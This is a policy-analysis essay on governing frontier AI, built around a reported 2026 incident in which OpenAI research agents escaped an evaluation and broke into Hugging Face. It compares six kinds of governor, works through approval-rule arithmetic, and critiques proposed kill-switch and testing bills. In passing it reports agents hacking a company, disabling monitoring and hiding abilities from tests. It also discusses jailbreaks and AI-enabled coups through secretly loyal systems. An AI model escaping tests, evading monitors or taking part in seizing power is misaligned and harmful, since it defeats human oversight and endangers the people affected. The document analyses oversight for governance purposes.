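A month earlier the commerce secretary had forced two Anthropic models offline over a disputed jailbreak, but the administration issued no comparable order when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. The reason may be partly legal, because the main model involved was an internal research model with no customers, so a licence requirement for foreign users would have achieved little. But the contrast also makes it harder to believe that the severity of an incident decides how the White House reacts.

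The non-binding White House Accord came on 29 September, 80 days after the intrusion began. The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Its leaders had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but attendees discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

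Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, is to build a system through which developers would report incidents. The Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, said it was considering making such reports mandatory. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he was thinking of a newer case, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He also said in a television interview that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. The principle is sensible, but his remark gives Hugging Face no new right to compensation.

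In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, 12 days after the intrusion began. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Both representatives cited the incident, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Lau and colleagues also list Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing models before release, but he introduced it the day OpenAI came forward, so he had probably drafted it earlier.

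Senators of both parties then questioned OpenAI separately (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The toughest questions came from Josh Hawley, a Republican whose subcommittee oversees disaster management. On 9 September, day 60, he sent Sam Altman 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after signs of trouble, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its account (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

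Congress passed no statute in response. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, more than two dozen House members formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of future incidents and advise Congress. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), subpoena power passes to Democrats on 3 January 2027, nearly six months after the intrusion.

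The Federal Trade Commission went further than Hawley's letter. In mid-October, about three months after the intrusion, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The subpoenas were part of a wider consumer-protection inquiry. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the incident probably widened the inquiry but did not start it. The commission had announced no penalty by early December. Its chairman is also one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders and may find it awkward to prosecute companies whose voluntary cooperation the Force seeks.

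### Europe, Australia and the international bodies

The EU's AI Office demanded documents and convened its scientific panel on 9 October, day 90, but it had not yet required OpenAI or Anthropic to change how they test their models. The Next Web warns that Europe's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the incident. But OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part and copied some private data. That gives European officials a better argument for jurisdiction than the internal model alone would.

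A separate intrusion affected an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the government until September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that a later lawsuit alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If that refers to the same intrusion, the government learned of it about three months after it happened.

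OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within two days of its own alert, perhaps because the victim had already gone public. It had more control over when to disclose the Australian incident. The hearing let elected representatives question the company in public, but it is not known to have led to any new Australian duty to report such incidents sooner.

No international body is known to have investigated either intrusion. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it would have been of little use to Australia, which is not part of it.

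### The lawsuit that produced a new number

In August, attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. It was actually an internal model that had escaped during a test, so rules that start at release did not cover it.

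California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, 128 days after the intrusion began. His two main claims are that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the community shares.

OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, a state with legal powers learned of incidents that the company had not voluntarily made public. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta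 nonetheless accuses the company of stonewalling.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other developers have had similar incidents, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, but that does not explain the gap between 27 and 80.

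The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could find far more violations if it counted each misleading statement to a customer separately. Bonta has also asked the court to order changes to the company's practices and to take any profits the company made from them. Either could matter much more than the penalties. A trial on his claims could be years away. Florida has separately asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

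### The six governors against the six yardsticks

The responses to the July intrusion, together with the earlier cases, support these ratings:

| | Speed | Democratic legitimacy | Technical competence | Resistance to capture | Openness to review | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executives** | **Strong.** Commerce forced two models offline within hours | **Strong.** Voters choose the president, though a second-term one never faces them again | **Mixed.** The NSA has deep expertise; the civilian testing center is small | **Weak.** Amazon's chief executive reached the treasury secretary the same day | **Weak.** Informal requests leave little to challenge | **Mixed.** Export controls can cut off foreign users but not stop foreign developers |
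| **Legislatures** | **Weak.** The EU took 51 months to put duties on general-purpose models into effect | **Strong.** Voters can remove the people who decide | **Weak.** Members rely on a few aides and outside experts | **Mixed.** Lobbyists must persuade many members, but election spending may deter some | **Strong.** Votes are public, and courts can usually test statutes | **Mixed.** The EU can bind any company that sells there |
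| **Expert regulators** | **Mixed.** The AI Office used its powers within a month but had fined nobody after four | **Mixed.** Elected officials appoint the heads | **Mixed.** Staff are skilled but few, and need developers' data | **Mixed.** They depend on industry for facts and, in the US, on the president for their jobs | **Strong.** Statutes can require notice, reasons and a right of reply | **Mixed.** They reach as far as their statute and market |
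| **Courts** | **Mixed.** Judge Lin blocked an order in 17 days; the authors' case took two years | **Weak.** Federal judges serve for life | **Weak.** Judges depend on the parties' experts | **Strong.** Judges have secure jobs, though rich litigants can settle to avoid precedents | **Strong.** Judges give written reasons, and losers can usually appeal | **Weak.** An American judge has little hold over a developer in China |
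| **Developers** | **Strong.** They can stop a test at once, if the warning reaches the right person | **Weak.** The public elects none of their directors | **Strong.** They have the models, the records and the staff | **Weak.** The people who decide also profit | **Weak.** Outsiders usually have nowhere to appeal | **Mixed.** They control their own models everywhere but no rival's |
| **International bodies** | **Weak.** No signatory ratified the Council of Europe's convention in its first year | **Weak.** Voters influence them only through several intermediaries | **Mixed.** The testing network has experts but cannot demand a model | **Weak.** Powerful states can cut funds or remove a director | **Weak.** A private person usually has nobody to appeal to | **Mixed.** They could reach furthest, but only where states consent |

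No governor is rated strong on more than two yardsticks. Expert regulators have no weak ratings, but this is partly because their row combines the AI Office with purely advisory institutes. A country that set up an advisory institute would not get the AI Office's powers.

Several other ratings depend on the country. A British prime minister with a large majority can usually pass a statute much faster than Congress can, so Parliament does better on speed and worse as an independent check. Chinese courts answer to the same party as the executive, so they would score poorly on resistance to political capture. The EU's market gives it reach that a small country's parliament lacks. Before *Trump v. Slaughter*, American regulators would have scored higher on resistance to political capture and lower on legitimacy, at least by Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning.

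### Must an overseer understand what it oversees?

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a similar comparison with a different set of tests. The paper rates six existing arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on:

- **legitimacy:** whether the reasons for decisions make sense to the people they bind;
- **accountability:** whether someone can demand an explanation and impose consequences;
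- **corrigibility:** whether an outside body can correct or stop the system;
- **non-domination:** whether the people affected can contest decisions;
- **subsidiarity:** whether authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well;
- **institutional resilience:** whether the arrangement survives the failure of one part.

Developers' voluntary commitments do worst, failing on four of the six criteria. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it cannot block a release, while the EU's AI Act is rated adequate on it. American regulation of AI in medical devices does best, with only one strained rating. The other two arrangements are oversight of sentencing software in American courts and nuclear inspection, which Rost includes as a model for AI.

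Speed and capture are not among these tests, which may be why the paper rates legislation and treaties more favorably than the record on AI justifies. It does test for resilience, which is a serious omission from the six yardsticks because a regulator that is fast and competent this year can be useless next year if everything depends on one director.

Rost argues that all six tests assume overseers can evaluate what they oversee without relying on it. That assumption becomes less likely to hold as models become more capable than the people checking them. The assumption matters most for legitimacy and non-domination, because people need to understand a decision to judge or contest it. Corrigibility depends less on understanding, because a regulator with the power to order a shutdown can do so without knowing how the model works.

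The June order against Anthropic fits this argument but also shows a danger in it, since an overseer with power but little understanding can stop a harmless model as easily as a harmful one.

The Hugging Face incident gives the argument less support. OpenAI's staff saw the behaviour in May, and investigators later reconstructed much of the attack from messages and written reasoning the agents had left. Better internal procedures might have prevented the attack. However, future agents may leave less to read. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents had disabled monitoring, and found a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

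Rost acknowledges that one person made all the ratings, and that the arrangements for the most capable models are also the newest and least powerful, so weak institutions could explain the pattern just as well as model capability. Without the voluntary commitments and the nuclear comparison, there is hardly a trend, with three, one, three and four strained or failing ratings from the least capable systems to the most.

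### How far one incident can be trusted

Comparing the six governors on the July intrusion is more informative than using six unrelated anecdotes, but it is still a single case. The governors were also reacting to Anthropic's break-ins, the approaching elections and June's shutdown, so it is hard to attribute any one response to the Hugging Face intrusion alone. Courts and legislatures would also look slow five months after almost any incident.

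This incident also came to light because Hugging Face, a technology company, could recognise an attack by AI agents and publish its findings within days. A small hospital might not have noticed such an attack. OpenAI had not made public more than 50 of the incidents it described to California, and most governors cannot respond to incidents they have never heard of. Judging the governors by a famous case therefore probably makes all of them look more alert than they are.

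The damage was limited too. Agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or applications, according to Xinhua. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, and the two companies investigated together. If the agents had shut down a hospital, the White House would probably have used emergency powers within hours, and injured patients would have had much stronger claims for damages than Hugging Face does.

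## Why set governors against one another instead of trusting one?

No governor of frontier AI is strong on more than two of the six yardsticks. A country could pick the least bad governor and give it as much money and power as possible. Many proposals instead give several governors overlapping powers, so that each can stop or expose the others' mistakes.

### Ambition against ambition

James Madison gave the best-known argument for overlapping powers in *Federalist 51* (1788), while defending the draft US Constitution. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," and wanted the people who run each branch to have both the legal means and the "personal motives" to resist the others.

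Each governor needs both the means and the motive to check the others. The UK's testing institute may want to stop a dangerous release, but it has no legal power to do so. A committee chair in Congress can subpoena the White House, but she may not want to embarrass a president of her own party.

Madison did not expect officials to be noble, and remarked that if angels governed, government would need no controls. An elected attorney general who sues a developer may want headlines as much as safety, but California's investigation still revealed more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

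Madison also thought that officials who depended on another branch for their pay would be independent in name only. The same worry applies to METR, which relied on free access from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's agents.

### A second sensor

The political scientist Martin Landau drew a similar lesson from engineering in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He opens with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder because the pilot could steer with other parts of the aircraft. He thought some overlap between public bodies made government reliable in the same way, though reformers tend to see it as waste. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors.

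The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one of them, so it had nothing to compare a false reading with. Two sensors that disagree reveal an error, and a third shows which of them is probably wrong. In July 2026 Hugging Face in effect provided a second check on OpenAI when it caught OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert.

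Duplicates help only if they fail for different reasons. Two sensors on the same faulty power supply will fail together.

### A third party in the room

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite look for a way to check the relationship between a regulator and a firm. They argue that a regulator who deals with a firm for years can win its cooperation, for example by overlooking a small breach that the firm fixes quickly, but the same familiarity makes capture and corruption easier. Rotating staff or giving officials less discretion reduces capture but also makes cooperation harder.

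Their solution is to bring in a public interest group. It would see the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with the firm and have the same right to take the firm to court. A developer would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. If the regulator quietly dropped a case, the group could pursue it, though in an American federal court it would still need standing.

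*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups work. A group might soften its position to keep its seat, or take money from a developer's competitor. It is also unclear which group should represent the public on frontier AI, since authors, civil liberties campaigners and safety researchers want different things. Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the seat, so a group that grew too close to the industry could lose it. That would help, but somebody would have to choose among the groups, and developers would lobby that person.

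### When the governor is the danger

Control of advanced AI might help a small group seize power, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" (2025). Davidson discusses the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025).

Anyone who attempts a coup today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do their work would remove much of this protection against coups, especially if the systems obeyed a single leader or had been secretly trained to be loyal to the plotter. The plotter could be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI developer.

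Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%.

A governor that can inspect, block or take over every frontier model would hold much of the power it is supposed to control. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a mild example, the company could refuse to help with domestic mass surveillance and then ask the courts for protection.

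The argument is speculative, because it assumes AI systems that can replace large numbers of competent people. It also conflicts with other safety measures, because spreading the most advanced systems among several companies and governments stops any single group from monopolising them but lets more people steal or misuse them. Letting several governors inspect a model is a reasonable compromise, since they can look for hidden loyalties without being able to use it for their own purposes.

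### Three governors and one release

Overlapping governors can mistakenly let a dangerous model through or block a safe one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows how the number of approvals required affects both kinds of mistake.

If each of n governors approves a release with probability p, and at least k must approve, the release goes ahead with probability

Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

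where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j governors out of n.

Suppose three governors review every release, and each passes 30% of dangerous models and blocks 20% of safe ones:

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models passed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One governor acting alone | 30% | 20% |
| All three | 0.3³ = 2.7% | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% |
| At least two of three | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% | 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% |
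| Any one of three | 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% | 0.2³ = 0.8% |

A majority vote of three governors approves fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than one governor alone. Requiring unanimity approves far fewer dangerous models, but it blocks almost half of the safe ones.

The best approval rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose one release in ten is dangerous. Over 100 releases, requiring unanimity stops about two more dangerous models than majority voting does, but it blocks about 35 more safe ones. Unanimity is worth requiring if a dangerous release does more than about 18 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If it does less than twice as much, one approval should be enough. A model that could help someone start an epidemic might well exceed that 18-fold threshold, but one that sometimes gives customers bad advice probably would not.

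### What if someone captures all three?

These figures assume that the governors make their mistakes independently. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) states this assumption explicitly.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a company or politician has captured all three governors, so that they approve everything. Even if all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%, roughly eight times as often as before. Adding governors barely helps if the same company or politician can capture them too, since even with ten the figure would be about 20%.

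If each governor instead had an independent 20% chance of capture, each would pass 44% of dangerous models, but only 8.5% would get past all three. Each governor is just as likely to be captured in both cases, but capturing one no longer means capturing the other two.

A country should therefore count independent governors rather than institutions. The same president can now dismiss the people who run the FTC, the Commerce Department and its testing center, so these should not be counted as three independent governors. A state attorney general, a federal judge and the EU's AI Office would be much harder to capture together, because different people choose and pay them.

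Honest governors can also fail together. If a model hides a dangerous ability from the standard test, three governors that rely on that test will all miss it, and the result will be the same as if someone had captured them. It may therefore be as important for governors to use different tests as to answer to different people.

Governors may also work less carefully when they know that others are checking. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models this by letting agencies choose how much effort to make. If each of three governors relied on the others so heavily that it passed 70% of dangerous models, 34% would get past all three, compared with 30% for one careful governor.

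### Vetoes over releases and vetoes over rules

Critics object that checks lead to paralysis, because every added veto point gives one more institution the power to stop a decision by itself.

The effect of a veto depends on what it blocks. Disagreement keeps a model off the market if three governors must approve its release, but it leaves developers free to release what they like if the House, the Senate and the president must approve a safety law. Even if each had an independent 80% chance of approving a good law, about half of good laws would fail. The United States has many vetoes over AI rules but no permanent veto over AI releases, so its checks protect developers more reliably than they protect the public.

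*The Decline of American Government*, by the legal scholar Richard Pildes, attributes political paralysis more to fragmentation than to polarisation. Party leaders have lost so much power over their own members that they may be unable to get them to vote for a compromise. A deal on federal and state AI laws would face the same problem.

When a legislature is deadlocked, the executive may act without it. Ferejohn (2012) recalls that the legislature of Germany's Weimar Republic was deadlocked twice, and the government ruled under emergency powers instead. In a much milder case in June 2026, Congress had passed no law on dangerous releases, so the commerce secretary adapted export rules that Congress had written for other purposes. Removing some obstacles to new laws could therefore reduce arbitrary government, provided that courts and others could still check how officials used those laws.

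Vetoes can also protect bad laws. *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson, 2013) questions the usual claim that separated powers make laws more moderate. A law that is hard to pass is also hard to repeal, so a party that briefly controls every veto point has a reason to pass an extreme law while it can. If such a party passed a permanent ban on state AI laws, the ban could easily outlast the party's majority.

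### Would rivals abroad gain?

If American reviews delay American models, Chinese developers may catch up. Their gain depends partly on whether governors review models at the same time or one after another.

Suppose each review takes 30 days, the longest period of early government access that Trump's June order allows. Three reviews in a row would take 90 days, three-quarters of a four-month doubling in AI's time horizon, while three at once would take 30. Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in sequence saves work, because later reviewers never see what an earlier one has rejected. With the error rates above, a safe model would need 2.44 reviews on average and a dangerous one 1.39, whereas simultaneous review would always take three. For frontier AI, saving two months is probably worth the extra work.

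A fast decision can help rivals too. Earlier scrutiny by Congress might have stopped the Commerce Department from approving some chip sales to China.

The objection is more serious where another country has no effective review. Anyone can download weights published in any country, so separate national reviews work like the example in which any one of three governors can approve a model, which lets through 65.7% of dangerous models. Another American veto would not stop a release in China. That is a good reason to seek agreements with China, but dropping American reviews would only add another country that approves everything.

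### Who takes the blame?

If three governors approve a model that then causes a disaster, each can blame the other two. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces this worry to Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that democratic responsibility requires clear lines of command. Voters can punish one minister more easily than a network of agencies.

A single authority can still leave blame unclear, though. When members of Congress questioned the Commerce Department's analysis of Fable 5, Jeffrey Kessler pointed to another part of the same department. The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill argues in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* that even a branch of government is not one actor, because the people and offices inside it have different incentives. She also doubts that anyone can measure the "balance" between branches. A promise to balance governors against one another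 is therefore too vague to be useful, and a law has to specify who may stop which actions.

Overlapping governors can also make it easier to find out what went wrong. The FAA had good reason to play down its mistakes in certifying the 737 MAX. The House committee that investigated those mistakes had less to hide because it had not certified the aircraft.

### When one party holds every branch

Madison expected officeholders to defend their own institution. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) that officeholders mostly side with their party. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, as it has more often than not since 1832, Congress has little reason to resist the president.

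Levinson and Pildes do not expect courts to fill the gap. Judges tend to uphold presidential actions that Congress has authorised or silently accepted, so strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary", according to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised Levinson and Pildes's article but thought it sometimes overstated its case. He mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who tried, with little success, to defend Congress's powers against a Republican president.

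New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* supports Levinson and Pildes with historical examples. Congress investigated Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair when Democrats controlled it and a Republican was president. The House's 737 MAX report also fits this pattern. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, while Trump was president and before the House committee investigated the crashes.

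The record on AI in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held Congress and the presidency, is more mixed. Congress did not overturn the order against Anthropic. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and Judge Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders. A Republican committee chair also published the administration's chip licensing records, though only after his party lost the midterm elections.

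A better explanation for such cases comes from the legal scholar Gregory Elinson, who argues that disagreement within parties matters more than whether one party controls the government, and that divided government has yet to produce a sustained defence of Congress's powers. Republicans already disagree about technology companies, states' rights and China, which gives some of them reasons to resist their president on AI. But Pildes blames the same kind of disagreement for paralysis, so a country may have to accept some paralysis to avoid an unchecked president.

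Elections can also create checks that a constitution does not. According to *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers*, parties and voting systems can separate powers that a constitution joins, or join powers that it separates. For example, a British prime minister who depends on a coalition partner may need that partner's consent to pass each important AI bill.

From January 2027, a Democratic Congress will have the means and the motive to investigate Trump's AI policy. That check could disappear at the next election. Levinson and Pildes would make it more durable by giving the minority party its own oversight powers. Fontana (2010) calls such arrangements "government in opposition" and discusses the risk that they lead to stalemate.

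### The best case for one strong authority

Perhaps the best reason to prefer one authority is that skilled people are scarce. If three governors compete for the few experts who can test a frontier model, all three may be mediocre. A single institution that hired those experts and paid them well might pass only 10% of dangerous models and block only 10% of safe ones. That would beat a majority vote of the three weaker governors on both measures.

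A single authority could also act within a day, give developers one set of rules and negotiate abroad without another agency contradicting it. It need not be a dictator. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who defend government led by the executive, argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than legal checks do. Ferejohn suggests that a country with such a government might want something closer to a parliamentary system, in which the executive must keep parliament's support to stay in office. A powerful AI minister whom parliament could quickly remove might be easier to control than five agencies that nobody fully understood.

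Sah gives the main argument against trusting a single governor. He compares a society to an investor who can divide her money among many independent managers or give it all to one. If the managers are equally good on average, her expected return is the same, but the result varies more with a single manager. He offers Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Idi Amin's Uganda as examples of how well and how badly concentrated authority can turn out. The variation matters even more if a bad result can push a country so low that it takes years to recover.

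Supporters of a single authority can reply that a country will choose its leader very carefully when so much depends on one person. Sah accepts that selection on merit is better than favouritism, but he notes that candidates learn how to pass the selection and that the qualities a society needs keep changing. An AI director chosen in 2024 for expertise in chatbots might have been poorly suited to dealing with a swarm of agents in 2026. Sah also doubts that coordination helps beyond a certain point, because people misunderstand each other and must wait for each other's decisions.

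The risk of capture reduces the single authority's advantage but does not remove it. With a 20% chance of capture, the skilled authority would pass 28% of dangerous models and block 8% of safe ones. If all three weaker governors had to approve, and each had its own 20% chance of capture, they would pass 8.5% of dangerous models but block 41% of safe ones. If one release in ten were dangerous, the three would do better only if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 15 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Publishing the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon would probably justify requiring all three approvals, because nobody could recall the weights, but a routine update to a chatbot that its developer can switch off probably would not.

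## What rules would make the checks work in practice?

Requiring three approvals before a release works only if everyone can wait for them. Once a dangerous model is in use, waiting may help an attacker, so one official has to be able to act alone. The law can still limit how long that official can act unchecked.

### The first three days

An emergency law should list the dangers that justify an order, so that nobody can issue one against a chatbot just because it embarrasses the president. It should also specify how much evidence an official needs to issue an order.

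Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a popular model. Switching the model off would cost its customers $20 million a day. If the report is right, attackers will do $400 million of damage a day while the model stays on. A shutdown is worth its cost if the report has more than a 5% chance of being right.

That low bar makes sense only for a few days. A credible report should be enough to start an order, but continuing it should require proof. If the chance is 10% and testers can settle the question in three days, a three-day shutdown costs $60 million and prevents $120 million of expected damage. But if nobody checks and the order lasts 18 days, as the one against Anthropic did in June, there is a 90% chance that the last 15 days will cost customers $300 million without preventing any damage.

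*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) proposes a new security review agency that would examine an acute threat within 72 hours. The agency could then impose a temporary order, but would have to get the finding independently validated and publish a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would only be checking one claimed exploit against results it already had. This is convincing for a jailbreak that someone can demonstrate, but less so for a suspicion that a model is hiding its goals. The order also comes only after the review, which could leave attackers three days to use the exploit. A law could allow a three-day order while the review takes place.

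Officials should also have to show that an order would remove the danger. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the UK's testing institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as good at a simulated cyberattack as Anthropic's first Mythos model. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that an attacker who lost access to one could have used the other.

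Written reasons let outsiders test such claims. Where the evidence is secret, officials can publish a summary and give the rest to judges and congressional committees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests that the Commerce Department's export control bureau should restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI, the department's testing centre. This would formally separate the tester from the enforcer, but both would still answer to the same secretary. The rule could also discourage developers from sharing bad news with CAISI, so the Atlantic Council adds that the threshold for a review should not depend on what they volunteer.

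The remedy should be the narrowest one that works. Rasser would require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats. In the example, suppose that blocking only requests about computer code would cost $2 million a day and prevent 90% of the damage. A full shutdown would be better only if the report had more than a 45% chance of being right.

### Orders that end by themselves

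Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Renewal has become routine. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued.

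For AI, the official who issues an order should not be able to renew it alone. The FRONTIER Act improves on the 1976 law by requiring a new finding for each renewal, but it still leaves that finding to the commerce secretary. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests a stronger rule for imminent dangers, under which a provisional restriction ends after a set period unless the government persuades a court to uphold it.

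The court would need a deadline too. Judge Lin blocked the orders against Anthropic in 17 days, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the company's other case. A law could give the court 14 days to rule, with one short extension if the developer caused the delay.

Even after a law expires automatically, agencies can keep using the powers it gave them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications through American companies without individual warrants, lapsed on 12 June 2026. Lau and colleagues report that agencies expected to continue collecting until March 2027 under existing certifications. The expiry clause in an AI law should therefore end existing orders as well as the power to issue new ones. The approaching Section 702 deadline still gave Congress some leverage, because senators had been close to a deal on modest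 reforms before a dispute over Trump's choice of acting intelligence director.

Presidents can also reinterpret a deadline. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires them to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and end it after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit, arguing that the campaign did not amount to "hostilities". The 48-hour report is still worth copying for AI. A developer could enforce the expiry date more easily than Congress could in 2011, because a developer that loses a product has standing to sue.

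### A kill switch and a 21-day preview

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents. These include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unexpectedly causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The response would have to be proportionate. Rules under the bill could also provide for slowing a model down or returning users to an earlier version, which would help a hospital that could not simply stop using the model.

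The bill's safeguards are weak. A developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime, and if the secretary hasn't answered after five days, the request counts as refused. The developer can also go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill doesn't set a deadline for the court to rule or a date when the order expires. The secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

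The trigger may also not cover the incidents that prompted calls for such a law. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak in tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the evaluation ended once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Even then, the bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others, and the main model in that attack had no customers. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the gap.

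Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would apply at an earlier stage but be less strict. A developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the NSA could advise the developer but not block the release, even if testing was unfinished.

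The minimum fine for withholding access is $100,000 a day, about 0.2% of daily revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. The Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The access clause sets no limit on what else the NSA may do with the weights, which is a serious omission if control of advanced AI could help someone seize power.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would decide which abilities make a model dangerous enough to fall under the rules. Five agencies would choose members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from developers. Members would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that directly and materially benefited them or their employers. It is unclear whether that rule would cover a vote for a threshold so high that it exempted every developer.

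### Power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and calls for mandatory outside testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Under a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

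Anthropic's framework suggests several limits on this power. The agency might have to sue for every remedy, or be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. It would also have to treat models with equivalent abilities alike, which would make it harder to punish a company for its politics.

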